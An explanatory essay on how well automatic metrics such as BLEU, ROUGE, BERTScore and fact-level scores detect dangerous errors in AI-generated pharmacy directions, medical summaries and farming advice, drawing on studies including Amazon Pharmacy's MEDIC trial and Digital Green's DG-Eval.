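Suppose that the scores of each system's answers have a standard deviation of 0.15, and that one system would average 0.03 more than the other over an unlimited number of questions. In a test with *n* questions, the gap measured in standard errors is

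$$z = \frac{d}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

where *d* is the true gap, *s* is the standard deviation, and the denominator is the standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves the measured gap. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, *z* also determines how often the system with the higher true average comes out ahead.

| Questions | Gap in standard errors | Higher-scoring system comes out ahead |
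|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 56% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 92% |
| 400 | 2.8 | 99.8% |

The comparison is little better than chance with one answer from each system, but it is usually right with 100. The formula treats the two sets of scores as independent, but systems normally answer the same questions, and a question that is hard to match lowers both scores. If the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the gap at 100 questions grows to 2.0 standard errors, and the system with the higher true average scores higher 98% of the time.

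A wrong dose produces a much smaller gap. In the 13-word rice instruction, writing 600 kg instead of 60 kg lowers ROUGE-1 by about 0.08. If a system makes that mistake in one answer out of 100 and is otherwise identical to its rival, its average falls by 0.0008. If scores are independent, a developer would need about 140,000 questions to detect this gap as reliably as 100 questions detect a gap of 0.03.

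Even a test of that size would help only if the two systems differed in no other way. Suppose the system that makes the mistake also phrases its advice a little more like the agronomist, which adds 0.01 to each of its scores and puts it 0.0092 ahead of the safer system. With 100 questions, the safer system would still come out ahead about a third of the time by chance, but with 10,000 it almost never would. Differences in style don't average out, so a larger test only makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

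Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how often each metric put a pair of systems in the wrong order, and how often it would still do so with an unlimited test set and perfectly reliable human ratings. They call the second figure bias. They made these estimates by repeatedly resampling data from 1,324 pairs of machine translation systems and 136 pairs of summarisation systems, all with human ratings.

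| Metric and task | Pairs in the wrong order | Wrong even with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, translation | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| BLEU, translation | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| ROUGE-4, summaries | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| BERTScore, summaries | 33.0% | 33.8% |

Adding more texts would not have removed most of the errors. For BERTScore on summaries, the second figure is slightly higher because chance occasionally corrects a wrong ranking in a finite test. BERTScore did far better on translations than on summaries, where it got about one pair in three wrong.

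Human ratings vary so much that a small panel can easily prefer the worse of two similar systems. Wei and Jia found that, in translation, BERTScore was as accurate as about 600 human judgements per system. Even a perfectly consistent rater would have to judge at least 10,000 translations to detect a difference of one point on a 100-point scale. A developer who can afford only 50 ratings might therefore do better with BERTScore, if the systems differ mainly in general quality.

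The analysis assumes that the human ratings are right on average. Many of the raters were crowdworkers, who may miss errors that a specialist would catch. If the raters overlook a fault, the metric's failure to penalise it doesn't count as bias. The ratings also gave no extra weight to dangerous mistakes. The 600-judgement figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many agronomists' reviews BERTScore could replace in a test of advice on pesticide doses.

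### Medical summaries

Three studies give overlap scores partial support, but they concern medical summaries, not advice. A reader can check a summary against the record it restates, but whether advice is right may depend on circumstances that nobody has written down.

Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Summarization*, asked ten physicians to compare GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and doctors' progress notes with summaries by human experts. The researchers then tested which metrics best tracked the physicians' preferences. BERTScore and MEDCON, which measures how many medical concepts two texts share, did best for correctness. BLEU tracked preferences for completeness better than the other metrics did, but preferences for conciseness worse, perhaps because a longer text has more chances to match the reference.

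All of these correlations were low, at about 0.2, and Van Veen and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is essential. They also point out faults in the references. The physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of comparisons and the human one in 19%, and judged the rest about equal. One human summary listed a urinary tract infection by mistake, so an exact copy of it would have scored higher on overlap than a version that correctly left the infection out.

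Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) reported higher correlations in a small preliminary study, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*. Six fairly small language models each summarised 30 patients' records for radiologists about to interpret an abdominal scan. Experts rated the 180 summaries, and the researchers compared those ratings with scores from BERTScore and an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade the summaries.

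| Correlation with experts' ratings | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Coherence and structure | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.22 |

BERTScore's lead on relevance is too small to mean much with 180 summaries, but its lead on coherence is larger. The summaries also varied widely in quality, with the six models' average relevance ratings ranging from 2.4 to 3.8 out of 5. BERTScore tends to agree better with experts when some of the texts are plainly bad, which may partly explain why it did so much better here than in the comparison with GPT-4.

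Beating this judge is a modest achievement, because it was a small model, compressed in a way that made its calculations less precise. It failed to detect the error in a summary that gave a patient's temperature as 39.0 °C instead of 36.6 °C. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that neither method reliably detects factual errors. Even when they combined all the overlap scores with all the judge's marks, the correlation with experts' findings of hallucinations was only 0.36, compared with 0.69 for relevance.

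The third study raises doubt about what a high overlap score measures. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) examined the summaries that physicians write when a patient leaves hospital. For each of 200 hospital stays, two language models each wrote a summary from the earlier notes. Another model then split every summary into atomic facts (single claims) and checked whether the notes supported each one and whether the other summary contained it.

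Only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries had support in the notes, compared with about 64% of the facts in the generated summaries. The unsupported facts were not necessarily wrong, because a physician may have decided on a new medicine or a follow-up visit after the last note. But a model that reproduced every supported fact would still have missed about four fifths of the facts in the physicians' summaries.

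Dua and colleagues measured agreement between the generated and physician-written summaries separately for supported and unsupported facts, then compared both with the overlap scores.

| Correlation across hospital stays | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, general-purpose model | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L, medical model | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| BLEU-4, general-purpose model | 0.04 | 0.43 |
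| BLEU-4, medical model | −0.06 | 0.36 |

ROUGE-L and BLEU mainly tracked agreement with the reference on facts that the models couldn't have found in the notes. BERTScore showed the same pattern for the general-purpose model, but for the medical model it showed no clear preference. A developer who chose the version with higher ROUGE-L might therefore get a system better at guessing a physician's plans but no better at reporting what happened in hospital. In advice, the same could happen if the agronomist who wrote the reference had seen a soil test that the farmer's question didn't mention. A system that happened to guess the dose based on that test would score higher than one that asked for the test.

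## What pharmacists found in an online pharmacy's generated directions

In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested systems that rewrite prescribers' directions for patients of Amazon Pharmacy. This task is narrower than answering a patient's or farmer's open question, because the prescriber has already chosen the medicine and the dose. The researchers scored the generated directions for overlap with approved ones and had pharmacists review them for errors, so the overlap scores can be compared directly with the pharmacists' findings.

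A prescriber might write "500 mg before procedure", which leaves the patient to work out how many tablets to take. A pharmacy technician types a clearer version, such as "take one tablet by mouth before procedure", and a pharmacist checks it. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the direction back for correction, the pharmacy counts it as a near miss.

### How MEDIC writes a direction

The researchers' own system, MEDIC (medication direction copilot), suggests a direction for the technician to use, edit or ignore. First, hundreds of fixed rules turn abbreviations, jargon and typing errors into standard English. A small language model then picks out the verb, the dose, the route (such as "by mouth"), the frequency and any extra information, such as "for pain". The model copies what the prescriber wrote, even if that is wrong. Finally, a program fills gaps from a catalogue of medicines,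 puts the parts in a fixed order and applies five safety rules.

MEDIC suggests no direction if a part of it conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet, or if it finds two values for the same part. It also suggests nothing if there is a dose but no verb, if the frequency is missing, or if the dose is missing for a tablet or capsule. The technician then has to write the direction without help.

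Experts labelled the parts of 1,000 past directions, and the researchers recombined those parts into 10,000 artificial directions to train the language model. The model mislabelled only six of the 160,484 parts in another 10,000 artificial directions. This is weak evidence of its accuracy on real prescriptions, because the researchers made the test directions the same way as the training ones.

### Overlap scores and potential near misses

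Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two other language models. They trained T5, a model designed to turn one text into another, on 1.5 million prescribers' directions, each paired with the version that pharmacists had approved. They also tested Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, with up to ten worked examples in its instructions.

Across 20,000 directions, T5 averaged 0.74 on BLEU and 0.87 on METEOR, which also counts synonyms as matches. MEDIC scored slightly lower on both, and Claude scored much lower. T5 scored higher partly because it corrected grammatical errors such as "two tablet".

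Pharmacists then reviewed the suggestions for 1,200 other prescriptions. They counted a suggestion as a potential near miss if it would have caused a near miss had a technician used it. T5 had 1.51 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), although it had again scored slightly higher on BLEU and METEOR. Claude, given ten examples, had the most potential near misses, 4.38 times as many as MEDIC (3.13 to 6.64), and also the lowest scores.

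The other model had better translation scores, but "that's not the right metric," says Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, in Stanford's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025). He thinks the models should be judged by which one's directions are safer for patients.

### Small changes and serious harm

Pais and colleagues say that small changes can be dangerous, such as writing "dissolve" for "take" or confusing "every 4 hours" with "every 12 hours". If the reference is "Take 1 tablet by mouth every 4 hours", writing 12 for 4 gives the patient a third of the intended medicine, but BLEU-4 is still 0.71, and the researchers describe scores above 0.7 as close to human level for some tasks. Their most serious example is methotrexate, which some patients take once a week. Changing one word in the directions, from "weekly" to "daily", can kill the patient.

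An earlier study of the same task, *PharmMT* (Li, Lester and colleagues, 2022), found a similar problem using the reference direction "take 1 tablet by mouth every morning and every evening". Replacing "and" with "&" gave a BLEU score of 0.70, and so did changing the dose to 10 tablets. METEOR scored the tenfold dose higher (0.98) than the version with "&" (0.91).

Pharmacists in the Amazon study also judged how much harm each potential near miss could have done, given the medicine involved. Severe errors were rare for both MEDIC and T5. The two systems didn't differ significantly on these or on dose and frequency errors, though there were few dose and frequency errors to compare. The evidence that MEDIC was safer than T5 therefore comes from the total count, which includes less dangerous mistakes.

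Claude had 5.87 times as many severe errors as MEDIC (2.1 to 19.0). One of its directions added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could be fatal, especially for a patient who also takes long-acting insulin at that time. But Claude was at a disadvantage because the researchers instructed it to print only a suggested direction, which gave it little opportunity to decline, and didn't give it the catalogue details that MEDIC had. When they added those details in a small test on invented prescriptions, the directions from Claude, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Pro improved. All three models date from 2023, so their errors are weak evidence about current models.

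### What MEDIC gained by declining

MEDIC suggested directions for about 80% of the prescriptions. On those, T5 had 0.58 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC (0.33 to 0.92). T5 also kept its slight lead on BLEU and METEOR when the researchers scored only those prescriptions. So when both systems answered, the system with the higher overlap scores also made fewer errors.

The two ratios show where T5's other errors were. MEDIC can't make an error when it suggests nothing, so its error count is the same for all the prescriptions as for those where it made a suggestion. If we set that count at 100, we can calculate the other error counts from the ratios.

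| Prescriptions | MEDIC | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIC made a suggestion (about 80%) | 100 | 58 |
| MEDIC declined (about 20%) | 0 | 93 |
| All | 100 | 151 |

More than 60% of T5's potential near misses came from the fifth of prescriptions that MEDIC declined. T5's error rate on those was about six times as high as on the rest. Amazon rounded the share that MEDIC didn't decline to 80%, the nearest multiple of 20%, so the true ratio could be between about four and 14. T5 also gave misleadingly high confidence scores on these difficult prescriptions, so the pharmacy couldn't have used the scores to decide when to ignore T5's suggestions.

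The zero in the table makes MEDIC look better than it is. Technicians still have to write the directions that MEDIC declines, and the comparison leaves out the mistakes they make. If their directions for those prescriptions contained more than 51 errors on the table's scale, a little over half of T5's 93, MEDIC's overall lead would disappear.

Declining to write a direction is also unhelpful when the direction would have been right. Amazon withheld the counts, but the width of the confidence intervals allows a rough estimate. If the systems' errors were independent, MEDIC probably had 30 to 40 potential near misses in the 1,200 prescriptions, or fewer if the systems tended to fail on the same ones. T5 would then have made at most about 37 errors on the 240 or so prescriptions that MEDIC declined, and would have written an acceptable direction for more than four in five of them.

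The two systems might work better together. If MEDIC's rules decided when to answer and T5 wrote the directions, the pharmacy would have 58 potential near misses on the table's scale instead of 100. *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français* (Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for combining approaches, from work on turning French dosage instructions into structured data. The extraction system was more precise, fine-tuned language models handled nuances of meaning better, and a combination reached 91% accuracy.

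Overlap scores give a developer little reason to let a system leave a direction blank. A blank shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero, while a direction that says "every 12 hours" instead of "every 4 hours" scores 0.71. If the developer leaves blanks out of the average, a system raises its score by skipping directions that are hard to match, whether or not they are dangerous.

PharmMT included a safety check that compared the dose, frequency and duration in each generated direction with the prescriber's, and went back to the prescriber's original text if they differed. Adding the check reduced BLEU from 67.2 to 66.2 and METEOR from 82.9 to 79.6, on a scale of 0 to 100, so choosing the version with the highest scores would have meant leaving the check out.

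Other tests of language models have the same flaw. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines ten influential ones and finds that only one gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. A simple remedy is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −*k* for a wrong answer. A system with probability *p* of being right then gains by answering only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

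If *k* is zero, guessing is always better than abstaining. If a wrong dose is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. But as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a system can avoid every mistake by refusing every question, so developers also need to report how often it answers.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions and found that even highly accurate ones often answered when they were uncertain. Adding an explicit option to decline helped, while larger models and more advanced prompts made little difference.

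### Near misses in live use

After the review, Amazon Pharmacy replaced its existing system, a mixture of fixed rules and machine learning, with MEDIC for a trial period. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%). MEDIC made suggestions more often than the old system, so the fall didn't come simply from withholding suggestions on more prescriptions. Technicians adopted more of the suggestions and edited fewer of those they adopted.

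Pais and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a before-and-after comparison, since changes in staff or in the mix of prescriptions could also have affected the result. MEDIC also warned technicians when the direction they typed differed from the prescriber's, so the 33% combines the effects of the warnings and the suggestions. In an earlier test, MEDIC had flagged 95.1% of 795 past near misses, but that test contained only known errors, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

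The trial also can't show whether BLEU would have predicted the improvement. The researchers left the old system out of the overlap comparison because it was hard to replicate, and they didn't try T5 or Claude in live use.

Near misses are a more direct measure of safety than word overlap, but they include only the errors that pharmacists catch. Suppose technicians make 100 errors and pharmacists catch 90. With a new system, technicians make 80 errors, but the directions look so polished that pharmacists check them less carefully and catch only 60. Near misses would fall by a third, while errors that reach patients would double from 10 to 20. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but the near-miss rate alone can't rule it out.

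Amazon's count of near misses comes from directions that pharmacists sent back, so it doesn't depend on voluntary reports, as many pharmacies' counts do. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies* quotes staff who might forget to report a near miss when the shop is busy, or who worry that a high count would get their pharmacy blacklisted.

The framework in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* includes a rate with a suitable denominator and a severity score for each event. Pais and colleagues measured near misses as a proportion of all directions but published only the relative change. A 33% fall could mean a drop from three in 100 directions to two, or from three in 10,000 to two. They also didn't report the severity of the near misses in the live trial.

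One company's study is enough to show that a system with slightly higher BLEU and METEOR scores can make more errors, since a single example proves it. The study is weaker evidence of how much MEDIC would help another pharmacy, because Amazon staff helped develop and test the system and all the prescriptions came from Amazon Pharmacy. It also excluded directions with more than one dose or frequency, such as one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime. These make up less than 2% of the pharmacy's directions but carry a higher risk of error.

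### Similar systems at other pharmacies

Other large pharmacy companies now use AI for the same task, but their public accounts contain little evidence about errors. Chain Store Age's *CVS Health embeds AI into pharmacy dispensing* describes language models that interpret prescribers' directions, and reports faster service but no error rates. Optum Rx has a tool that standardises directions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Optum Rx uses AI to boost pharmacy efficiency*. Amazon executives say in Fierce Healthcare's *How Amazon Pharmacy is using AI to deliver medications faster* that generative AI has raised processing speed by more than 90%, and that a pharmacist still verifies every prescription.

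Safety rules like MEDIC's can also cause errors. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested a system that reads prescriptions on the user's device and has a safeguard meant to repair doses. The safeguard corrected some doses but sometimes took numbers from neighbouring lines. In eight cases the system named the medicine correctly but got the dosing wrong, and the safeguard caused seven of those errors.

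## Checking each claim against facts verified by experts

PharmMT's safety check could compare each generated direction with a prescription. A farmer's question has no such record, so someone first has to write down the right product, dose and timing. Digital Green is a development organisation whose FarmerChat service has handled more than 1.5 million questions in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. It has written down these facts for farming in the Indian state of Bihar. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* describes the organisation's test, DG-Eval, which splits expert and generated advice into atomic facts, or single checkable claims, and compares the two lists.

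### From a corrected answer to two lists of facts

Agronomists correct errors in a language model's answers to farmers' questions and add local detail, such as which pesticide formulations are approved in the area. The Bihar dataset has 11,966 corrected answers. A language model then splits each answer into facts, about nine per answer and 110,723 in all. It merges recommendations that differ only in phrasing and looks for conflicting facts. Serious conflicts go back to experts for review.

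One printed example is an instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, when the soil is moist. The model splits this into five facts: the amount, the number of doses, the date of each dose and the need for moist soil.

To score a new answer, a language model splits it in the same way and looks for a match for each verified fact. The wording can differ, so "60 kilograms per hectare, applied three weeks after transplanting" matches a fact that specifies 60 kg/ha at 21 days. The correct rice answer lost most of its ROUGE score because of this kind of rewording. Advice to apply urea "after transplanting" doesn't match, because it leaves out the dose and the date.

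Recall is the share of verified facts that match a generated fact, and precision is the share of generated facts that match a verified one. F1 combines the two as in ROUGE.

A separate contradiction check looks for conflicts between the two lists, such as different numbers for the same thing, or "do" in one and "do not" in the other. In Digital Green's example, the verified dose of the insecticide imidacloprid is 0.5 ml per litre of water, so a generated dose of 5 ml counts as a serious contradiction.

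### What F1 hides

Suppose agronomists have verified four facts about fertilising rice: apply 60 kg of urea per hectare, apply it 21 days after transplanting, make sure the soil is moist, and don't spread it before heavy rain. A system answers, "Apply 600 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting, while the soil is moist." Two of its three claims are right, the dose is wrong, and the rain warning is missing. Recall is 2/4, precision is 2/3 and F1 is 4/7, or 0.57.

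The table compares this answer with three other invented ones.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 kg, right date, moist soil | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Right date, moist soil, and a true tip that isn't on the list | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Right date and moist soil only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 600 kg, everything else right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

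The first answer has the same F1 as one that merely leaves out the dose and the rain warning and adds a useful tip. An answer with a tenfold overdose has the highest F1. Only the number of contradictions distinguishes the dangerous answers from the incomplete ones.

An error lowers the score more when a metric counts facts instead of words. If an answer has nine facts of 13 words each and its only error is a wrong dose, F1 over facts falls by 0.11, while ROUGE-1 falls by less than 0.01. But the answer still has an F1 of 0.89, even though it recommends an overdose.

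A similar test for American farms has no separate safeguard against dangerous errors. In *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture*, Zaremehrjerdi, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label each statement in an answer as supported, unsupported or contradictory, and to list missing facts. Contradictory and unsupported statements both lower precision, and an answer passes if its F1 is at least 0.8. An answer that gets nine of ten reference facts right but one dose wrong has an F1 of 0.9, so it passes. The researchers chose 0.8 because experts consistently found answers at that level complete and satisfactory. Passing answers may therefore seldom be dangerous, but the rule doesn't guarantee that. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed on 36 of the 100 questions.

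### Results after training on verified facts

Digital Green also used its verified facts to fine-tune (further train) GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on farmers' questions paired with the facts that answer them. It also trained some versions on synthetic answers that language models had drafted from manuals, video transcripts and web searches. The table shows the results on 1,197 questions held out from training.

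| GPT-4o mini | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| 12,000 examples from experts | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| 62,000 mixed examples | 23.6% | 54.9% | 33.0% |
| 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |

With the experts' examples, F1 rose only because recall nearly doubled. For a question with nine verified facts, the percentages imply that the original model made about four claims, one of which had no match, and that the tuned model made eight or nine, about four of which had no match. These counts are only a rough guide, since Digital Green estimates that the number of claims rose by only about 40%. The unmatched claims could be errors or sound advice that the agronomists didn't include. Digital Green accepts the loss of precision because it considers leaving out a dose or a precaution riskier than adding something slightly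 imprecise. That is reasonable if the additions are harmless, but the scores don't show whether they are.

The tuned model also had an advantage in this test. It was trained on the same agronomists' answers, split into facts by the same process, so it could learn which points they usually include. A model that knew just as much about farming but chose different points would have lower recall.

In a blind comparison of the original and tuned models, the agronomists preferred the tuned model's answer in 203 of 308 pairs (65.9%), which suggests that the improvement was real. They had to pick one answer from each pair and judged overall quality, so the result is evidence of better answers in general, but not specifically of safer doses.

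The direct evidence on safety is thin. On 200 pesticide questions, tuned models contradicted the verified facts in 1.4% of cases and untuned ones in 3.2%, or about three cases against six. If both were equally prone to contradictions, nine cases would split at least this unevenly about half the time. A test would need roughly 1,100 questions per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A second model also turned the tuned models' facts into friendly advice with safety precautions, so it isn't clear how much the tuning contributed to the lower figure. Digital Green itself calls the result preliminary.

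The organisation argues that standard measures of generated text miss what matters for safety in farming, but it didn't score these answers with BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore. Those metrics might have ranked the two versions of GPT-4o mini in the same order, because training on the agronomists' facts probably also brought the model's wording closer to theirs.

### Checking against Wikipedia or retrieved text

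Two better-known fact-level measures gave the opposite result. FActScore is the share of an answer's atomic facts that a chosen source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (*FActScore*, 2023) developed it using biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia. They split sentences into atomic facts because a sentence is often only partly right. In their data, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their definition gives every fact equal weight and assumes the source doesn't contradict itself. *Ragas* (2023) defines a similar measure, faithfulness, as the share of an answer's statements that follow from the text the system retrieved.

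In Digital Green's tests, fine-tuning GPT-4o mini lowered its FActScore from 0.72 to 0.68 and its Ragas score from 0.81 to 0.76. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* offers two explanations. The first is that neither metric can measure the improvement, because FActScore relies on Wikipedia, which lacks specialised farming knowledge, and Ragas measures agreement with retrieved documents rather than with experts. The second is that the fine-tuned model makes claims that are harder to verify in general sources.

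FActScore, Ragas's faithfulness and DG-Eval's precision all measure the share of a model's claims that have support, and all three fell for the tuned model. DG-Eval's precision dropped from 64.3% to 53.3%, but its F1 still rose because F1 also includes recall, which the other two metrics leave out. If agronomists marked a sample of the unmatched claims as true or false, Digital Green could find out whether the lower precision reflects gaps in the reference material or real mistakes.

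The Ragas figures are also hard to interpret, because neither version of the model retrieves any text before it answers.

Retrieved text can still help find errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that checking medical answers against retrieved text caught some planted errors that rubrics missed, but also flagged some of the original answers.

### True additions and very short answers

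DG-Eval calculates precision as if the experts' list were complete, so a correct claim that isn't on the list counts against an answer as much as a false one. The same is true of BLEU and ROUGE with their reference texts.

The safest way to get high precision is therefore to make few claims. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest precision in Digital Green's test, 94.2%, but its recall was only 13.4%. That works out to about 1.3 claims for every nine verified facts. *Core* (2024) warns that a model could also raise its factual precision by stating the obvious or repeating itself.

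Counting only contradictions gives an even greater advantage to answers that say little. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a score based on the absence of contradictions was about 0.90 when a system answered biomedical questions using retrieved passages. It rose to 0.978 without passages, because there was nothing to contradict.

*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that does not penalise an answer for adding true information. Doctors at K Health, an online clinic, answered 201 patients' questions and divided their answers into 1,589 statements. They marked 892 as essential and the rest as merely useful. A language model compares each statement with the whole generated answer. The two scores are the share of essential statements that the generated answer includes and the number of statements of either kind that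 it contradicts.

In one case, the doctors wrote that combining buspirone and sertraline, drugs for anxiety and depression, may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The generated answer states that the two have no known major interactions, which counts as a contradiction. K-QA never splits the generated answer into separate claims, so an addition is penalized only if it conflicts with something the doctors wrote. This spares true additions, but it can also miss invented ones, such as a recommendation to add a third drug. An empty answer has no contradictions, although it also includes none of the essential statements.

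In both K-QA and DG-Eval, a language model does the matching. Manes and colleagues checked K-QA's matching on 402 statements, and the model agreed with the majority of three doctors 83% of the time, about as often as any two of the doctors agreed with each other. Digital Green doesn't report a comparable check for DG-Eval. Its matching instructions give the crop and the farming practice priority over doses and timing, and none of the printed examples has a wrong dose, so the model might match "apply 600 kg of urea" to the 60 kg fact. The contradiction check should still catch the overdose, but recall and precision would both be too high.

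### Wrong products and outdated facts

The contradiction check is better suited to wrong numbers than to wrong products. Digital Green's rules don't count a different nutrient, or a different method for the same goal, as a contradiction. This makes sense when a system adds advice, since a field may need both zinc and iron. But if a system recommends potash instead of urea, the error counts as one missing fact and one unmatched claim, not as a contradiction. The check might miss a wrong insecticide in the same way.

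In Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (2026) compares each draft with a database of registered pesticide ingredients and crop growth stages, and a local expert then verifies the advice before it reaches the farmer. This should catch an unregistered pesticide, though a registered one can still be the wrong choice for a particular pest.

Doses are easier to check automatically where official ranges exist. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali advice service that compares every dose with the retrieved guidance and with ranges from Bangladesh's agricultural and rice research institutes. The system deletes any sentence whose dose lacks support or falls outside the range. The check caught 114 of the 118 dose errors that the researchers planted in copies of 38 verified answers, and it rejected none of the originals. With so few originals, the true false-alarm rate could still be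 as high as about 8%.

Unlike a system's average F1, this check can stop a particular recommended overdose from reaching the farmer. But it covers only claims about doses, and deleting a sentence can leave the farmer with a product and no dose.

Any list of verified facts also goes out of date. Digital Green notes that pesticide approvals and resistance can change within one to three years. Until the list is updated, a system that repeats the old recommendation would still get full marks, and one that gives the new recommendation would be marked as contradicting the experts.

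### Why medical advice is hard to split

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change its meaning. For *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) collected 300 replies from doctors to patients on Reddit and had a language model rewrite them with more explanation and sympathy. They then split the rewritten replies using FActScore's instructions, which Min and colleagues had written for biographies.

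According to one reply, if certain tests are uncommon, the patient's doctors may suggest a specialist who knows those tests better. The splitter produced the claims "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The first two state the condition as fact, and the third leaves it out.

Other claims, such as "I spoke to your doctor," were impossible to check against a textbook. Instructions such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" are also hard to verify, because medical references mostly consist of statements rather than instructions. DG-Eval largely avoids this second problem because many of its verified facts are also instructions.

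Huang and colleagues wrote new splitting instructions, also called MedScore, that include examples of medical advice. They compared these with FActScore's instructions and with VeriScore, which uses a model trained to extract only claims that can be checked. Two people labelled the claims from three answers as valid or invalid. A claim was invalid if, for example, it left out a condition, added information or repeated another claim. The last two columns give the average share of claims judged true across the larger set of answers, excluding answers from which a splitter extracted no claims.

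| Splitter | Claims from three answers | Valid claims | True according to GPT-4o | True according to medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 | 32% | 45% |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 | 70% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 | 82% | 65% |

The same set of answers can look mostly false or mostly true depending on the method used to split them into claims. FActScore's scores were low partly because it produced claims that the doctors never made. VeriScore's claims were nearly all valid, but it produced only nine valid claims where MedScore produced 28. It also found nothing to check in 44 of the 300 answers, so it would miss a wrong dose in any of them.

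Three answers are a very small sample, and other researchers have had better results. *MedFact* (2025) reports that human checkers found no errors in the splitting for 100 Chinese medical questions. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors reviewed 469 facts taken from 200 sentences of scientific conclusions, and the researchers called the splitting reliable based on the doctors' ratings. Scientific conclusions are probably easier to split because they contain fewer asides and instructions than a reply to a patient.

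Even MedScore can lose a critical detail. One answer about rapid weight loss mentions starvation and laxatives, then adds "however do not recommend". MedScore turned the laxative part into "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss." A checker would probably mark that claim true, even though it omits the warning.

Splitting the urea instruction into five facts, as DG-Eval does, has a similar weakness. Suppose a system tells the farmer to apply 120 kg per hectare after 21 days and another 120 kg after 45 days, which is twice the total the agronomists recommended. If the splitter separates the amount from the dates, the facts about the amount, the number of doses and the timing could all still match the verified facts.

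### Keeping linked claims together

One remedy is to check linked claims as a unit. The doctors who worked on K-QA did this by hand for a question about high blood pressure in people with diabetes. One of their statements is that treatment includes either ACE inhibitors or ARBs, two kinds of blood-pressure drug, "but not both". If they had split it into two statements, each recommending one kind of drug, an answer that prescribed both would have matched both statements.

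*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 276 medical answers that doctors had already helped divide into 5,755 labelled claims. Annotators grouped these claims into 2,524 snippets that keep related clauses together, such as a laboratory result and its normal range. Language models then judged each claim and each snippet true or false from their own knowledge. GPT-5.4's F1 score for identifying false ones rose from 0.32 with single claims to 0.43 with snippets. Part of the gain came from clearer wording, but for snippets that combined several claims, grouping accounted for about three quarters of the gain.

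When a program did the grouping, GPT-5.4 performed just as well, but four of the other five models did worse than with single claims. An F1 of 0.43 is still low. If precision and recall were equal, the model would miss 57% of the false snippets, and 57% of its warnings would be false alarms. A model that judges medical advice from memory is a poor substitute for a list of facts that doctors have checked.

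The annotators also judged every snippet both as a general medical statement and as advice for the patient in the question. The two verdicts differed for 124 snippets, or 4.9%. Farming advice has the same problem. If a farmer mentions having just spread manure but the verified fact doesn't account for this, an answer that recommends the usual dose of urea still gets full marks, even though that dose is now too high.

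## Expert review, rubrics and language models as graders

An agronomist who reads the farmer's question as well as the answer can notice the manure and recommend less urea. Unlike overlap scores, expert reviewers can also accept correct advice that differs from the reference answer, spot a missing warning, and judge whether the advice could do harm or is wrong for this farmer's field and budget.

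Experts are expensive and have little time, so developers also use LLM judges and rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria written in advance.

### How experts review farming advice

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* describes how Digital Green's experts produced the corrected answers behind its verified facts. Four reviewers, each with five to ten years' experience, rate every answer from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance to the farmer's situation. They also mark the passages that need correcting and write a better version.

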